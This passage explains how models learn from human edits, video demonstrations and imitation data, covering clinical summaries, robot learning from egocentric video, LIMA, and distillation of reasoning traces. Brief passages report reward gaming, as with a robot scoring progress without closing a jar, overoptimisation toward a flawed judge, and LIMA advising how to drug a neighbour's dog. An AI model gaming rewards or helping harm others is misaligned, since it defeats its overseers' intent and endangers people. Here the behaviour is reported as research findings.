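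Nurse practitioners reached a similar conclusion when they compared summaries for ten admissions without knowing which model had written them. They found the model trained on raw edits less well grounded than the original model in eight cases and better grounded in two. The model trained without ungrounded edits was better grounded than the original in three cases, equal in six and worse in one.

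With personal edits undone as well, five summaries were better grounded than the original model's, one was equal and four were worse. For Qwen and Llama, this stricter filter gave the highest scores on automatic measures of support, but overlap improved less. The software was also poor at recognising personal edits, agreeing with the experts in only 13 of 25 cases.

The filter may have worked partly because GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and sorted them. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them instead, Qwen's support recovered only to 83.5% and its accuracy to 2.9. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had read, which would make some grounded additions look ungrounded.

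Training on the clinicians' own complete summaries also lowered every measure of support for all three models, so the problem isn't limited to edits. DPO would probably have the same problem, since preferring the version with the unexplained laboratory result would also reward the model for inventing such details. Jeong and colleagues trained only by imitation, so their study doesn't test whether DPO would.

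### Errors that survive the editor

Even an editor who adds nothing from outside may pass on the model's mistakes. In a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, a translation system turned "cadnano", a program mentioned in a TED talk, into "Caboano", and the participants left the wrong name in place. Another speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today." The system applied "today" to the looking instead of the ocean, and the editor then wrote that the speaker studied the chemistry of the seas daily. The edited sentence reads well, so nothing prompts anyone to check it. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect.

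Editors can also change a draft more than it needs. The participants left only 3 sentences (0.3%) untouched when correcting translations, but 26% when marking errors in translations of similar quality. Many corrections therefore replaced wording that was already adequate, and imitation or DPO would train on these changes as if they mattered. The participants could also reword nearly every sentence and still miss errors in meaning.

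Having other people review a draft before someone edits it may help. For HelpSteer3, three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer, and a separate group edited it using the feedback of the three who agreed most. Wang and colleagues note that different reviewers may find different faults even when they agree on overall quality. They did not compare this arrangement with a single editor, so they did not measure whether it helps.

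### What an untouched passage means

An editor may leave a sentence alone because it is right, because its error is hard to see, or because the editor ran out of time. Imitation treats all three cases as approval, and so does scoring a draft by how much the editor changed. DPO relies less on this assumption because text shared by the original and edited versions largely cancels out in its loss.

Misra and colleagues ran the clearest test of this problem, because they knew that their simulated "partial users" had ignored some of their own preferences when editing. On summaries, imitating these edits taught the model almost nothing useful. Paid editors also leave known faults in place. Wang and colleagues had to remove feedback that the editor had apparently not acted on, because the model would otherwise have learned to ignore criticism.

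An editor could mark each paragraph as checked or unchecked, and the developer could then mask the unchecked ones during training. This adds work, and an editor who misses an error can still mark its paragraph as checked.

### Recording why the text changed

A clinician who changes "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" in a model's draft may have seen the drug in the notes or may remember prescribing it. The edited text is the same either way, but it teaches the model to read the notes more carefully only if the drug appears there. Jeong and colleagues had to infer the reason for an edit afterwards. This can be hard even for experts, since they were unanimous on whether an edit was global or personal in only 16 of 25 cases.

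It is easier to ask editors to explain their changes when they make them. Lin and colleagues have annotators highlight factual and logical errors and add a note about each. The HelpSteer3 editors wrote a summary of their changes, and software compared it with the feedback to check which criticisms they had addressed. Early in the project, many editors had ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought was wrong. These edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bad edits were shorter partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. A model trained on the bad edits could learn to leave things out, even though nobody had decided that shorter answers were better.

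### Drafts that need a different plan

Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a brown stain on the ceiling, and the draft explains how to paint over it. An editor may correct the drying time and recommend a better primer, but a roofer answering from scratch would probably start by looking for a leak. Someone asked to edit the draft has little reason to make that change, because it would mean throwing most of the draft away.

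The available data can't show how often editors would choose a new plan, because the researchers mostly ruled out that option. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that most annotators had found unhelpful, since these would have needed a complete rewrite. Outside coding, editing changed the average length of the remaining answers by less than 100 characters. Jeong and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to keep the draft's structure while correcting the content, and let it reorganise the text only afterwards, to match the clinician's style.

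The theory of Misra and colleagues points to the same weakness. Its guarantee for imitation depends on γ, the chance that an edit turns a draft into the best answer. If the draft's whole approach is wrong, γ is close to zero, and the edited text may be barely closer to the ideal than the draft.

Generating several drafts can supply some of the missing variety. Wang and colleagues built a system from their feedback and editing models, and it improved when it started from more drafts. It reached 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, which in March 2025 was ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. That score reflects the whole system, not just the human edits. More drafts help only if at least one takes a sensible approach. If they all recommend paint, the developer needs the roofer to write a full answer.

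## What video demonstrations can and cannot teach

A video of a person at work lacks the commands that behaviour cloning needs, whereas an edited draft at least contains the words the editor typed. Developers have to infer the commands from the video or use the frames for something else.

Most of the recent robot projects use egocentric video, which people record with a camera worn on the head or body. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and sorts it into four groups by what developers extract from the video.

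### What the camera records

The table describes a video of someone opening a jar of jam.

| In the video | Not in the video |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps | The command for each movement |
| The objects and their positions | How hard the hand squeezes and twists |
| The path of each hand while it is in view | Contacts hidden behind the fingers or the jar |
| The outcome, an open jar | What the person intended at each moment |

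A video shows little about how hard a person grips an object. Suppose someone holds a half-kilogram jar between thumb and forefinger. To stop it slipping, each must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where m is the jar's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and glass. That is about 5 newtons if μ is 0.5, and about 10 if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25. People adjust their grip by touch, but videos of the two grips look almost the same, so a robot that copies only the finger positions may drop the wet jar.

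Teleoperated recordings often lack touch measurements too. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that such measurements are not yet standard in large robot datasets. But the recordings do contain the robot's commands, which can reveal some of the force, as with the gripper that closes on a sponge.

Video can also obscure the contact between hand and object. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, note that hands and held objects often cover the most informative part of the picture. They also find that current models are better at naming the objects in a video than at interpreting what the person does with them. Telling "take" from "put" may depend on a few frames around the moment of contact.

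Even a complete record of a person's movements would not close the embodiment gap, the differences in shape, joints, senses and strength between a human body and a robot. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EXE*, use 102 numbers to describe the pose of two human hands at one moment, but only 20 for a robot with two grippers. In their example, a person grasps a cup from above with five fingers, while a robot clamps it from the side. Both movements are correct, but the robot can't work out its own by copying the person's joint angles.

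### Guessing the action between two frames

An inverse dynamics model is a network that infers which action led from one frame to the next. Its task is easier than a policy's because its input includes later frames. When a player in a video game stands in front of a tree, a policy has to predict whether the player will chop it down, walk past it or open a menu. An inverse dynamics model can infer that the player pressed the mouse button because the axe swings in the later frames.

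In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used this idea to train a model to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. Contractors played the game while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. The team trained a second model, called an inverse dynamics model, on 1,962 hours of this play. On contractor recordings it had not trained on, this second model predicted keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

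The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web. They trained a filter on 8,800 images that contractors had sorted, and used it to remove segments with channel logos, a picture of the player's face or the wrong game mode. About 70,000 hours remained, 36 times as much as the contractors' play.

The inverse dynamics model labelled these hours with its guesses, and a policy learned from them by behaviour cloning:

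L = −Σ log π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ), where aₜ comes from p_IDM(aₜ | o₁ … o_T)

Here o₁ … o_T are the frames of the video, and p_IDM is the inverse dynamics model. The policy π receives only the frames up to time t, because a player can't see the future. The loss treats the inverse dynamics model's wrong predictions as the player's real actions, so if the model regularly confuses two keys, the policy will learn to confuse them too.

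The contractors' gameplay was much more useful for training an inverse dynamics model to label video than for training a policy directly. The inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a behaviour-cloning model to predict actions equally well, and it was already fairly accurate with 100 hours of data.

Without further training, the policy could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which players need for most other tools. But it built an average of 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the contractors built 5.44. One likely reason is that it learned from players with many different goals, which the labels did not record. It also receives only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), so it has no record of what it was trying to do a minute earlier.

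Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy on narrower sets of demonstrations, including videos of people starting a new game and recordings of contractors building a simple house. The fine-tuned policy got as far as making stone tools. After reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which take a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

Reinforcement learning could hardly have started without the video. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that attacks at random half the time would manage this less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The policy trained on video could already collect logs when reinforcement learning began.

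### Screen recordings

Minecraft suited learning from video because the model used the same mouse and keyboard controls as the people in the videos. Models that operate ordinary computer programs also use these controls, and the web has many recordings of people demonstrating software.

Action labels are easier to collect for computer tasks than for robots. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes an inverse dynamics model that predicts the action between two successive screens. It was trained on more than 600,000 automatically labelled transitions from real websites. The model then turned web videos into step-by-step examples. Adding these examples to the prompts of existing models improved their scores on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, by up to 3 percentage points.

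*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes software that extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. After further pretraining on these steps, a model's success rate on a revised version of OSWorld rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. The 70% improvement reported in the paper is relative to the starting rate. The model gained 6.5 percentage points and still failed more than five tasks in six.

On another test, which scores single steps, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.3%. If a task took five steps and every step had to be right, those accuracies would give success rates of 11% and 16%. These rates are close to the OSWorld scores, partly by luck because the tests contain different tasks, but the calculation shows how a modest gain per step can produce a large relative gain in completed tasks.

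These models didn't have to overcome an embodiment gap or infer forces. Their remaining failures must have other causes, such as wrong action labels, recordings that don't show why people acted as they did, or the models' own limits.

### Turning a hand into a gripper

For robots, the most direct approach is to convert a human demonstration into one that looks as if a robot had performed it. This is the first of the survey's four groups. Software tracks the person's hands and the objects, works out a robot movement that would have the same effect, and often replaces the human arm in the picture with a drawing of the robot. Converting the movement is called retargeting.

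In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on human demonstrations, without any robot data. A demonstrator wears glasses that track the head and hands. Software treats the thumb and index finger as the two jaws of a gripper. The midpoint between the fingertips gives the gripper's position, and the distance between them gives its opening. The policy learns only whether the gripper should be open or closed, not how hard it should squeeze.

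The software also erases the person's arm from each image, fills in the background and draws a gripper in its place. It then records each hand's position relative to each object, which matters more for a grasp than where either is in the room. The camera can't reliably track an object once a hand has covered it, so the software treats the object as moving rigidly with the hand. As a result, the training data doesn't show when an object slips between the fingers.

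The team trained a robot on 30 minutes of human video for each of four tasks. It had to put a croissant on a plate, take nested cups apart and restack them, hold a spray head over a flower pot while opening a valve, and turn a table's crank three times. Its average success rate was 92.5% over 40 trials per task. With half as much video, the rate was 75.0%. An ACT policy, the type described earlier, succeeded in 51.2% of trials after training on 30 minutes of teleoperation per task.

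The comparison behind the reported 41-point lead over teleoperation changes the policy as well as the data. A human demonstration also took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so the half-hour of data contained roughly 45 human demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones. This speed is a real advantage of human video, but it means the result doesn't show that one human demonstration is more useful than one teleoperated one.

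Success depended heavily on how the software used the video. Wang, He and colleagues also trained five earlier methods on the same human recordings, with the same tracking software, and these methods succeeded in 1.9% to 45.0% of trials. The weakest ones represented the scene as points in space without recording which object each point belonged to, and they mostly failed because the gripper arrived beside the object.

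### Using part of the demonstration

Methods in the survey's second group extract selected signals from a video, such as the path of the hand, the places where people touch an object, or how close the task is to completion. They don't try to turn the whole video into a robot recording.

An estimate of progress can serve as a reward, so the robot learns by trying actions and keeping those that bring it closer to the goal. But a model that estimates progress from elapsed time will count a pause as progress, and one that relies on appearance may count a lid resting on a jar as a closed jar. Reinforcement learning would then train the robot to get a high score without closing the jar.

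*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each hand or gripper moves in one second and describes the movement in a sentence such as "move forward 3 cm, rotate clockwise 14 degrees, and close gripper". The same format works for people and robots, and a model already trained on ordinary text can interpret it more easily than arbitrary action codes. For some recordings, Google's Gemini model also wrote a short explanation of why the movement made sense, such as that both palms were touching the dough and had to pull it towards the body.

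During training, the main network learns by predicting the sentences, and a smaller network learns to turn the main network's output into exact movements. The robot doesn't write any text while it works.

The reported gain on a real two-armed robot is 44.9 points of task progress over the strongest alternative way of representing actions. The table shows average progress, in per cent, across five kinds of task, with 10 to 12 trials each. FAST and OAT are existing methods that convert movements into codes instead of words.

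| Action format | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 44.5 | 80.1 |
| FAST codes | 35.2 | 26.1 |
| OAT codes | 18.0 | 25.6 |

The 44.9-point gap is between a model given explanations, which scored 80.1, and one without them, which scored 35.2. Changing the codes to words accounts for 9.3 points of the gap, and adding explanations for the other 35.6. Explanations did not help every format, since progress with FAST codes fell when the team added them.

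All the models in the table trained on both human and robot recordings, so none of these figures measures the value of human video. Zha and colleagues tested that separately in a simulator that no model had trained on, with 14 tasks and 100 attempts at each. Adding human recordings raised the success rate from 7.2% to 16.4% for models trained without explanations, and from 18.4% to 38.3% for models trained with them. The gain was larger with explanations partly because most of them described human recordings, so the robot-only model had fewer explanations to learn from as well as fewer recordings.

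### Pretraining only the visual part

In the survey's third group, developers also use human video, but only to train the network that processes images. They then connect that network to a policy, which learns its actions from robot demonstrations. The human video needs no action labels because the training targets come from the frames or from written descriptions.

Developers train vision networks with three main kinds of target. The network can learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, to match a clip with its description, or to give frames similar representations if they are close in time and different ones if they are far apart. R3M, a widely cited example, combines the last two and was trained on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of video of everyday activity. R3M then stays fixed while a policy learns to use its output.

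None of these targets is specifically about control. A network can fill in a kitchen background perfectly and still miss whether a finger touches a switch. Closeness in time is also a poor guide to the state of a task, because the frames just before and after the touch are neighbours, but the robot needs to detect the difference between them. Descriptions have a similar weakness. As Wang, Wu and colleagues point out, recognising a cup doesn't establish whether someone is picking it up or pushing it.

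These networks can still reduce the number of robot demonstrations a policy needs, since the policy doesn't have to learn from scratch what a cup looks like. But it learns how to move entirely from the robot data.

### A code for the change between frames

The fourth group tries to learn about actions from video without tracking hands or collecting keypresses. A network compares two frames and summarises the change between them in a short code, called a latent action. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) describes one version, in which the frames are about one second apart.

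The network turns the two frames into a list of numbers. Software then replaces this list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. If the list is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first entry is closer, so it becomes the code. In a typical system, a second network receives the earlier frame and the code and predicts the later frame. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook to reduce the prediction error.

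The code has to be small, or the first network could copy the later frame into it. A single choice from 32 entries, for example, carries only five bits, so the code should record the main change between frames, such as a hand moving left.

The largest change between video frames may come from something other than an action. When the person wearing the camera turns their head, nearly every pixel changes even if their hand is still, and switching on a lamp has a similar effect. The code may then describe camera movement or lighting instead of the action. Developers try to prevent this by giving the network the written instruction, marking the hands in the image, or requiring a code from one camera to predict the view from another.

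Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by learning their codes from tracked hand positions instead of images. They also split each movement into two parts. The position of the wrist or gripper goes into a codebook that people and robots share, because a hand and a gripper move to roughly the same place when reaching for a cup. Finger joints, gripper opening and rotation go into separate codebooks for each kind of body. The model learns only the shared part from human recordings, and the final stage of training uses robot data alone.

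A model can learn from video a code for a movement such as "hand moves left", but the code doesn't specify which motors a robot should turn. Another network has to learn the connection between codes and motor commands from recordings that include both images and commands. Some systems instead learn to predict future frames, so that a robot can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. These systems also need robot data, because human video doesn't show how a scene responds to a particular robot's commands.

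### How much robot data is still necessary

Wang, Wu and colleagues describe what kind of robot data each group needs but don't give typical hours.

| What developers take from the video | What they still need |
|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations in robot form | Sometimes no robot demonstrations, but camera calibration and often a scan of the workspace |
| Hand paths, places to touch or progress | Usually robot demonstrations, or practice on the robot when the signal is a reward |
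| Visual features | Robot demonstrations of the tasks |
| Codes or predictions of future frames | Robot recordings with commands, to connect the codes or predictions to the robot's actions |

Projects differ widely in how much robot data they combine with human recordings. HumanEgo used no robot demonstrations, while EgoLAP's training batches were one quarter human recordings and three quarters robot recordings. *HuGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the hours of data used in each stage of training a humanoid robot. The first stage used about 1,350 hours of human recordings and 322 hours of simulated robot data, and the second used 418 hours of humanoid teleoperation. To teach the robot to pick up and drop a cola can, the team then added 400 human demonstrations, totaling about two and a half hours, and 110 teleoperated ones, totaling 50 minutes.

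Liu and colleagues say that human demonstrations significantly increased success on the cola task. They had a practical reason to want fewer teleoperated demonstrations, since the robot's joints sometimes overheated and shut it down. But the robot also relied on an existing controller to keep its balance and move its joints, so the human recordings didn't have to teach it to stand up.

### Why a robot model needs varied experience first

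A robot model that has already learned from many robots and places can make better use of human video. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this at Physical Intelligence by varying how many scenes, tasks and types of robot a model had learned from before they fine-tuned it. Human video added nothing useful until this earlier training was varied enough, and the benefit was largest for the most broadly trained model.

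The team treated the person as another kind of robot. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and calculated a path for the palm, which the model learned to predict just as it did a gripper's path. They left out the opening and closing of the hand because it was too hard to estimate, so the model learned only from robot data when to close its gripper.

Each of the four tests included something that appeared only in the human recordings. For two of them, the team recorded people in a home where the robot had never worked. In the third, people cleared new objects from a table. In the fourth, they sorted eggs by colour, while the robot data only showed eggs going into cartons. For each test, half of the fine-tuning data came from the human recordings and half from the most similar robot task. The table compares the resulting scores with those after fine-tuning on robot data alone.

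| Test | Hours of human video | Robot data only (%) | With human video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in a new home | 3 | 32 | 71 |
| Tidy a dresser in a new home | 3 | 25 | 50 |
| Clear new objects from a table | 3 | 53 | 63 |
| Sort eggs by colour | 5 | 57 | 78 |

Kareer and colleagues say that human video nearly doubled performance, a claim that fits the first two tests better than the last two. The gains are still large for so little video. In the egg test, the robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, and it learned from the video which carton to choose. This concerns the order and purpose of movements, which a camera records well.

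The team also compared the model's internal responses to human and robot images. Without robot pretraining, the two sets of responses formed separate groups, and they overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied. A model trained on examples of several different grippers opening a drawer may more easily process a hand as another tool for opening drawers. The overlap and the scores rose together, but this doesn't prove that the overlap caused the improvement.

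These people also repeated each task on request and kept their hands in view, unlike someone filming their day. The result therefore only indirectly supports the hope that robots can learn from any video on the internet.

### Tasks that depend on touch

HumanEgo's results are the best evidence here that a robot can handle some contact without recordings of force. Opening the valve and turning the crank both require the robot to keep hold of something that resists. The robot watered the flowers in 95% of 40 trials, although with so few trials the true rate could be as low as about 84%.

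In both tasks, a firm grip and roughly the right path may be enough. Pushing a stiff plug into a socket is harder, because the plug can jam at an angle that the camera can't see, and a robot that keeps following the recorded path only pushes harder. The door-opening test described earlier showed a similar problem, since a stiff robot failed more often than a compliant one with the same operator.

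EgoLAP acknowledges that its descriptions may miss details that fast tasks with a lot of contact require. Each description covers a whole second and rounds movements to the nearest centimetre and rotations to the nearest five degrees. A plug can jam and come free within that second without the description recording it. The smaller network does learn exact paths, but for human recordings these are paths of the hand, which still don't record the force it applies.

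More hours of ordinary video won't supply the missing measurements of touch and force. A model trained on a very large collection might guess from how people handle wet glass that it needs a firmer grip, but the model would need other data to learn how firm. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest adding a limited amount of video with synchronised touch or force readings, or letting the robot correct itself using its own sensors. They want tests to count slips and excessive force as well as completed tasks, because a robot can finish a task while nearly crushing the object.

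### Short tasks and general skill

Researchers often call these results zero-shot, but they use the term for quite different achievements. In HumanEgo, it means that the robot learned without robot demonstrations, though it had half an hour of human video of the test task. EgoLAP uses it for a model that had not trained on the exact arrangement of arms and cameras in the test but had learned from thousands of hours of robot data, much of it from the same type of robot.

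HumanEgo's 92.5% success rate applies to four short tasks that someone had just demonstrated. If a household job required ten such tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete the job in 46% of attempts. It would also need new recordings for each task it didn't know.

EgoLAP was tested on a wider range of tasks without new demonstrations, and its best success rate in the unfamiliar simulator was 38.3%. Adding human video roughly doubled the success rate in both of the team's comparisons, so more video may raise it further. But the team only compared some human video with none, so the results don't show whether ten times as much would help or where the gains would stop.

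## How demonstration quality affects a fine-tuned language model

Researchers at Meta reported twice in 2023 that a small set of good demonstrations could work better for fine-tuning a language model than a much larger set of mediocre ones. Robot developers, however, may still gain a lot from more hours of video.

### A thousand careful answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 of these from community websites, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and 50 from an existing dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. To keep the style uniform, they automatically filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

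Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use. One of their tests supports this well. They fine-tuned their model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples that included no multi-turn conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After they added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples can hardly have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it needed.

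To compare quality with quantity, the team trained a smaller model on different sets of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 6. The model trained on 2,000 filtered answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not improve the score. But the filter selected for tone and length as well as readers' votes, so correctness may explain only part of the half-point difference. ChatGPT may also have given higher grades to answers that resembled its own.

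A small dataset also has few examples of some kinds of request. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed how to respond to a harmful request. The model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In one prompt, a user wanted something to slip to a neighbour's barking dog that would look natural, and LIMA recommended a medicine.

### When the model writes as well as its annotators

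Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they got notably better results when they set aside millions of examples from outside datasets and used a smaller number of answers they had commissioned themselves. They stopped after collecting 27,540 annotations. The resulting models differed markedly depending on which company had supplied the annotators.

The researchers also manually compared the annotators' answers with the newly trained model's answers on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive. They shifted their effort from demonstrations to comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

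Touvron and colleagues don't report how often the model's answer was better, so their evidence is weaker than a proper trial would provide. It does fit with Anthropic's finding that crowdworkers slightly preferred a model's replies to those of professional writers. Once a model writes about as well as its annotators, it learns little from more answers of the same kind. Suppose the annotators' answers and the model's both average 7 out of 10. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats answers that score 5 and 9 as equally correct, so the model won't learn to match the 9s unless someone picks them out.

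### Copying ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

A demonstrator much better than the model should have more to teach it. In 2023 many developers therefore fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, which cost far less than human ones. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

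Results on tests with known answers were very different. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Base model | No imitation | General ChatGPT data | ChatGPT data resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

General imitation made both models worse. It also did not raise scores in mathematics, programming or academic knowledge, however much data the team added. The crowdworkers had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT used a list, the original model also used one only 13% of the time, but this rose to 81% after training on 150 million tokens. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one learning algorithm improved on another, an imitation model matched the structure and confident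 tone of ChatGPT's answer, but its own answer was completely inaccurate.

The scoring may explain part of the drop on Natural Questions, because an answer counts only if it exactly matches a reference and the models had just been trained to write conversationally. The scores in the last column may be inflated, since those models were trained on 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test. Even so, the larger model made up 7 of the 11 points that separated it from ChatGPT, which suggests that imitation can change more than a model's style if the examples cover the skill being tested.

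Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved scores much more than additional imitation data did. They advised developers to work on better base models instead of relying on imitation, which they saw as a shortcut.

### Copying long reasoning since 2025

LIMA, Llama 2 and the ChatGPT study are now mainly of historical interest, because imitation has since produced large gains in the areas where it had seemed to fail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and six smaller models trained on its output. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 worked solutions, called reasoning traces, including their false starts and corrections. It kept those that were correct and readable, and trained existing open models on them by ordinary SFT. Training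 a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation.

*Bespoke-Stratos*, Bespoke Labs' announcement of its own distilled model, compares three models with 7 billion parameters. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA is the science test mentioned earlier, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5, without traces | Bespoke Labs' model, 17,000 traces | DeepSeek's model, 800,000 traces |
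|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 37.8 | 44.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, all problems | 31.9 | 36.1 | 46.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Distillation improved every overall score but not the scores on the hardest programming problems. The AIME figures are rough because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so scores vary a lot between runs, as Hugging Face warns in its description of OpenR1-Distill-7B, another distilled model. DeepSeek itself reported 55.5 where Bespoke Labs measured 43.3. DeepSeek also started from a different version of Qwen, so the number of traces isn't the only difference between the last two columns.

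DeepSeek's larger distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, according to *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a product page from the hosting company DeepInfra. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models did better with distillation than with the reinforcement learning used on the large model.

Several things could explain why imitation worked so much better than in 2023. A reasoning trace contains the steps that lead to an answer, whereas a typical ChatGPT reply from 2023 gave the result with a short explanation. The filter removed wrong solutions, and the base models were stronger. The traces also concentrated on the skills that the tests measured, which had already helped in the ChatGPT study. There was also much more text. At an assumed average of 5,000 tokens per trace, 800,000 traces contain 4 billion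 tokens, about 27 times as many as the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. These comparisons don't show which factor mattered most.

The debate over quality and quantity has continued with reasoning traces. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) claims state-of-the-art results in mathematics and programming from only 800 carefully chosen examples. But it compares its model with others fine-tuned from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. If its own model also started from that one, it had already been trained on 800,000 examples before the 800 were added.

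R1's success doesn't show that human demonstrations would work as well, because people did not write the traces. People could hardly have written all 800,000 solutions, which would have cost $160 million at $200 each, the price of a usable solution in the earlier chemist example. Experts would also tend to leave out their false starts.

### What pooling can correct

DeepSeek's small models learned from a much stronger model, but human demonstrators are often weaker than the developer would like. A model trained on their demonstrations then has to do better than the people it imitates. The simplest way this can happen is that different people's mistakes cancel out, as with the mistakes about Australia's capital.

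Suppose three people independently answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total probability of 78.4%. If all three are instead wrong on the same 30% of questions, the majority is also right 70% of the time.

Most groups probably fall between these extremes. The next table shows how often the majority is right. In its middle column, everyone gets the same 20% of the questions wrong and makes independent mistakes on 12.5% of the rest, so each person is still right on 70% of all questions.

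| Number of people | Independent mistakes (%) | Partly shared mistakes (%) | Identical mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| 11 | 92.2 | 79.9 | 70.0 |

When people share some of their mistakes, their majority answer is right at most 80% of the time, and three people are enough to get most of the way to that limit. After that, the developer gains more from adding one person who knows the answers to the difficult fifth of the questions than from adding a hundred more people like the first three, provided the developer knows whom to trust.

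SFT has the same weakness, although it pools answers without a formal vote.

### Models that outdo weak teachers

A pretrained model may also have learned things its demonstrators don't know. Ye and colleagues measured how much this helps. They needed demonstrators who often made mistakes on tasks with known answers, so they first used small language models. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to half of the training questions and had it answer the other half. They then trained a larger model on these answers, including the mistakes. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 7 or 70 billion.

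The larger model did better than its teacher on every task. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers, so it had copied many of the teacher's mistakes.

A plausible explanation is that correct answers have more in common than wrong ones do. Suppose the teacher solves 60 of 100 similar word problems and makes various mistakes on the other 40. The correct method explains all 60 correct answers, and the larger model may have partly learned it in pretraining. It could reproduce the mistakes only by memorising each one. But if the teacher always forgets to convert minutes into hours, the larger model can learn that mistake as easily as the correct method, because it also follows a simple rule.

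Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the hurried crowdworkers described earlier, who together answered 1,000 instructions. Each worker had 15 instructions and three easy attention checks. Workers weren't allowed to search for answers, so the one who misunderstood "random forest" couldn't look it up. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on other workers' answers explained the term correctly. The model could draw on its pretraining, so none of those workers needed to have explained the term.

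### Improving the dataset with comparisons

After SFT, Ye and colleagues used DPO to train the models on comparisons. When the judge was unreliable, this improved the models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

The paper traces the problem to β, the number in the DPO loss that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. A small β lets the model change a lot, which worked best when the judge was always right. With an unreliable judge, a small β instead let the model learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly preferred, which is called overoptimisation. A large β prevents this, but it also keeps the model close to the version that had copied the demonstrators' mistakes.

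Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't trained on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
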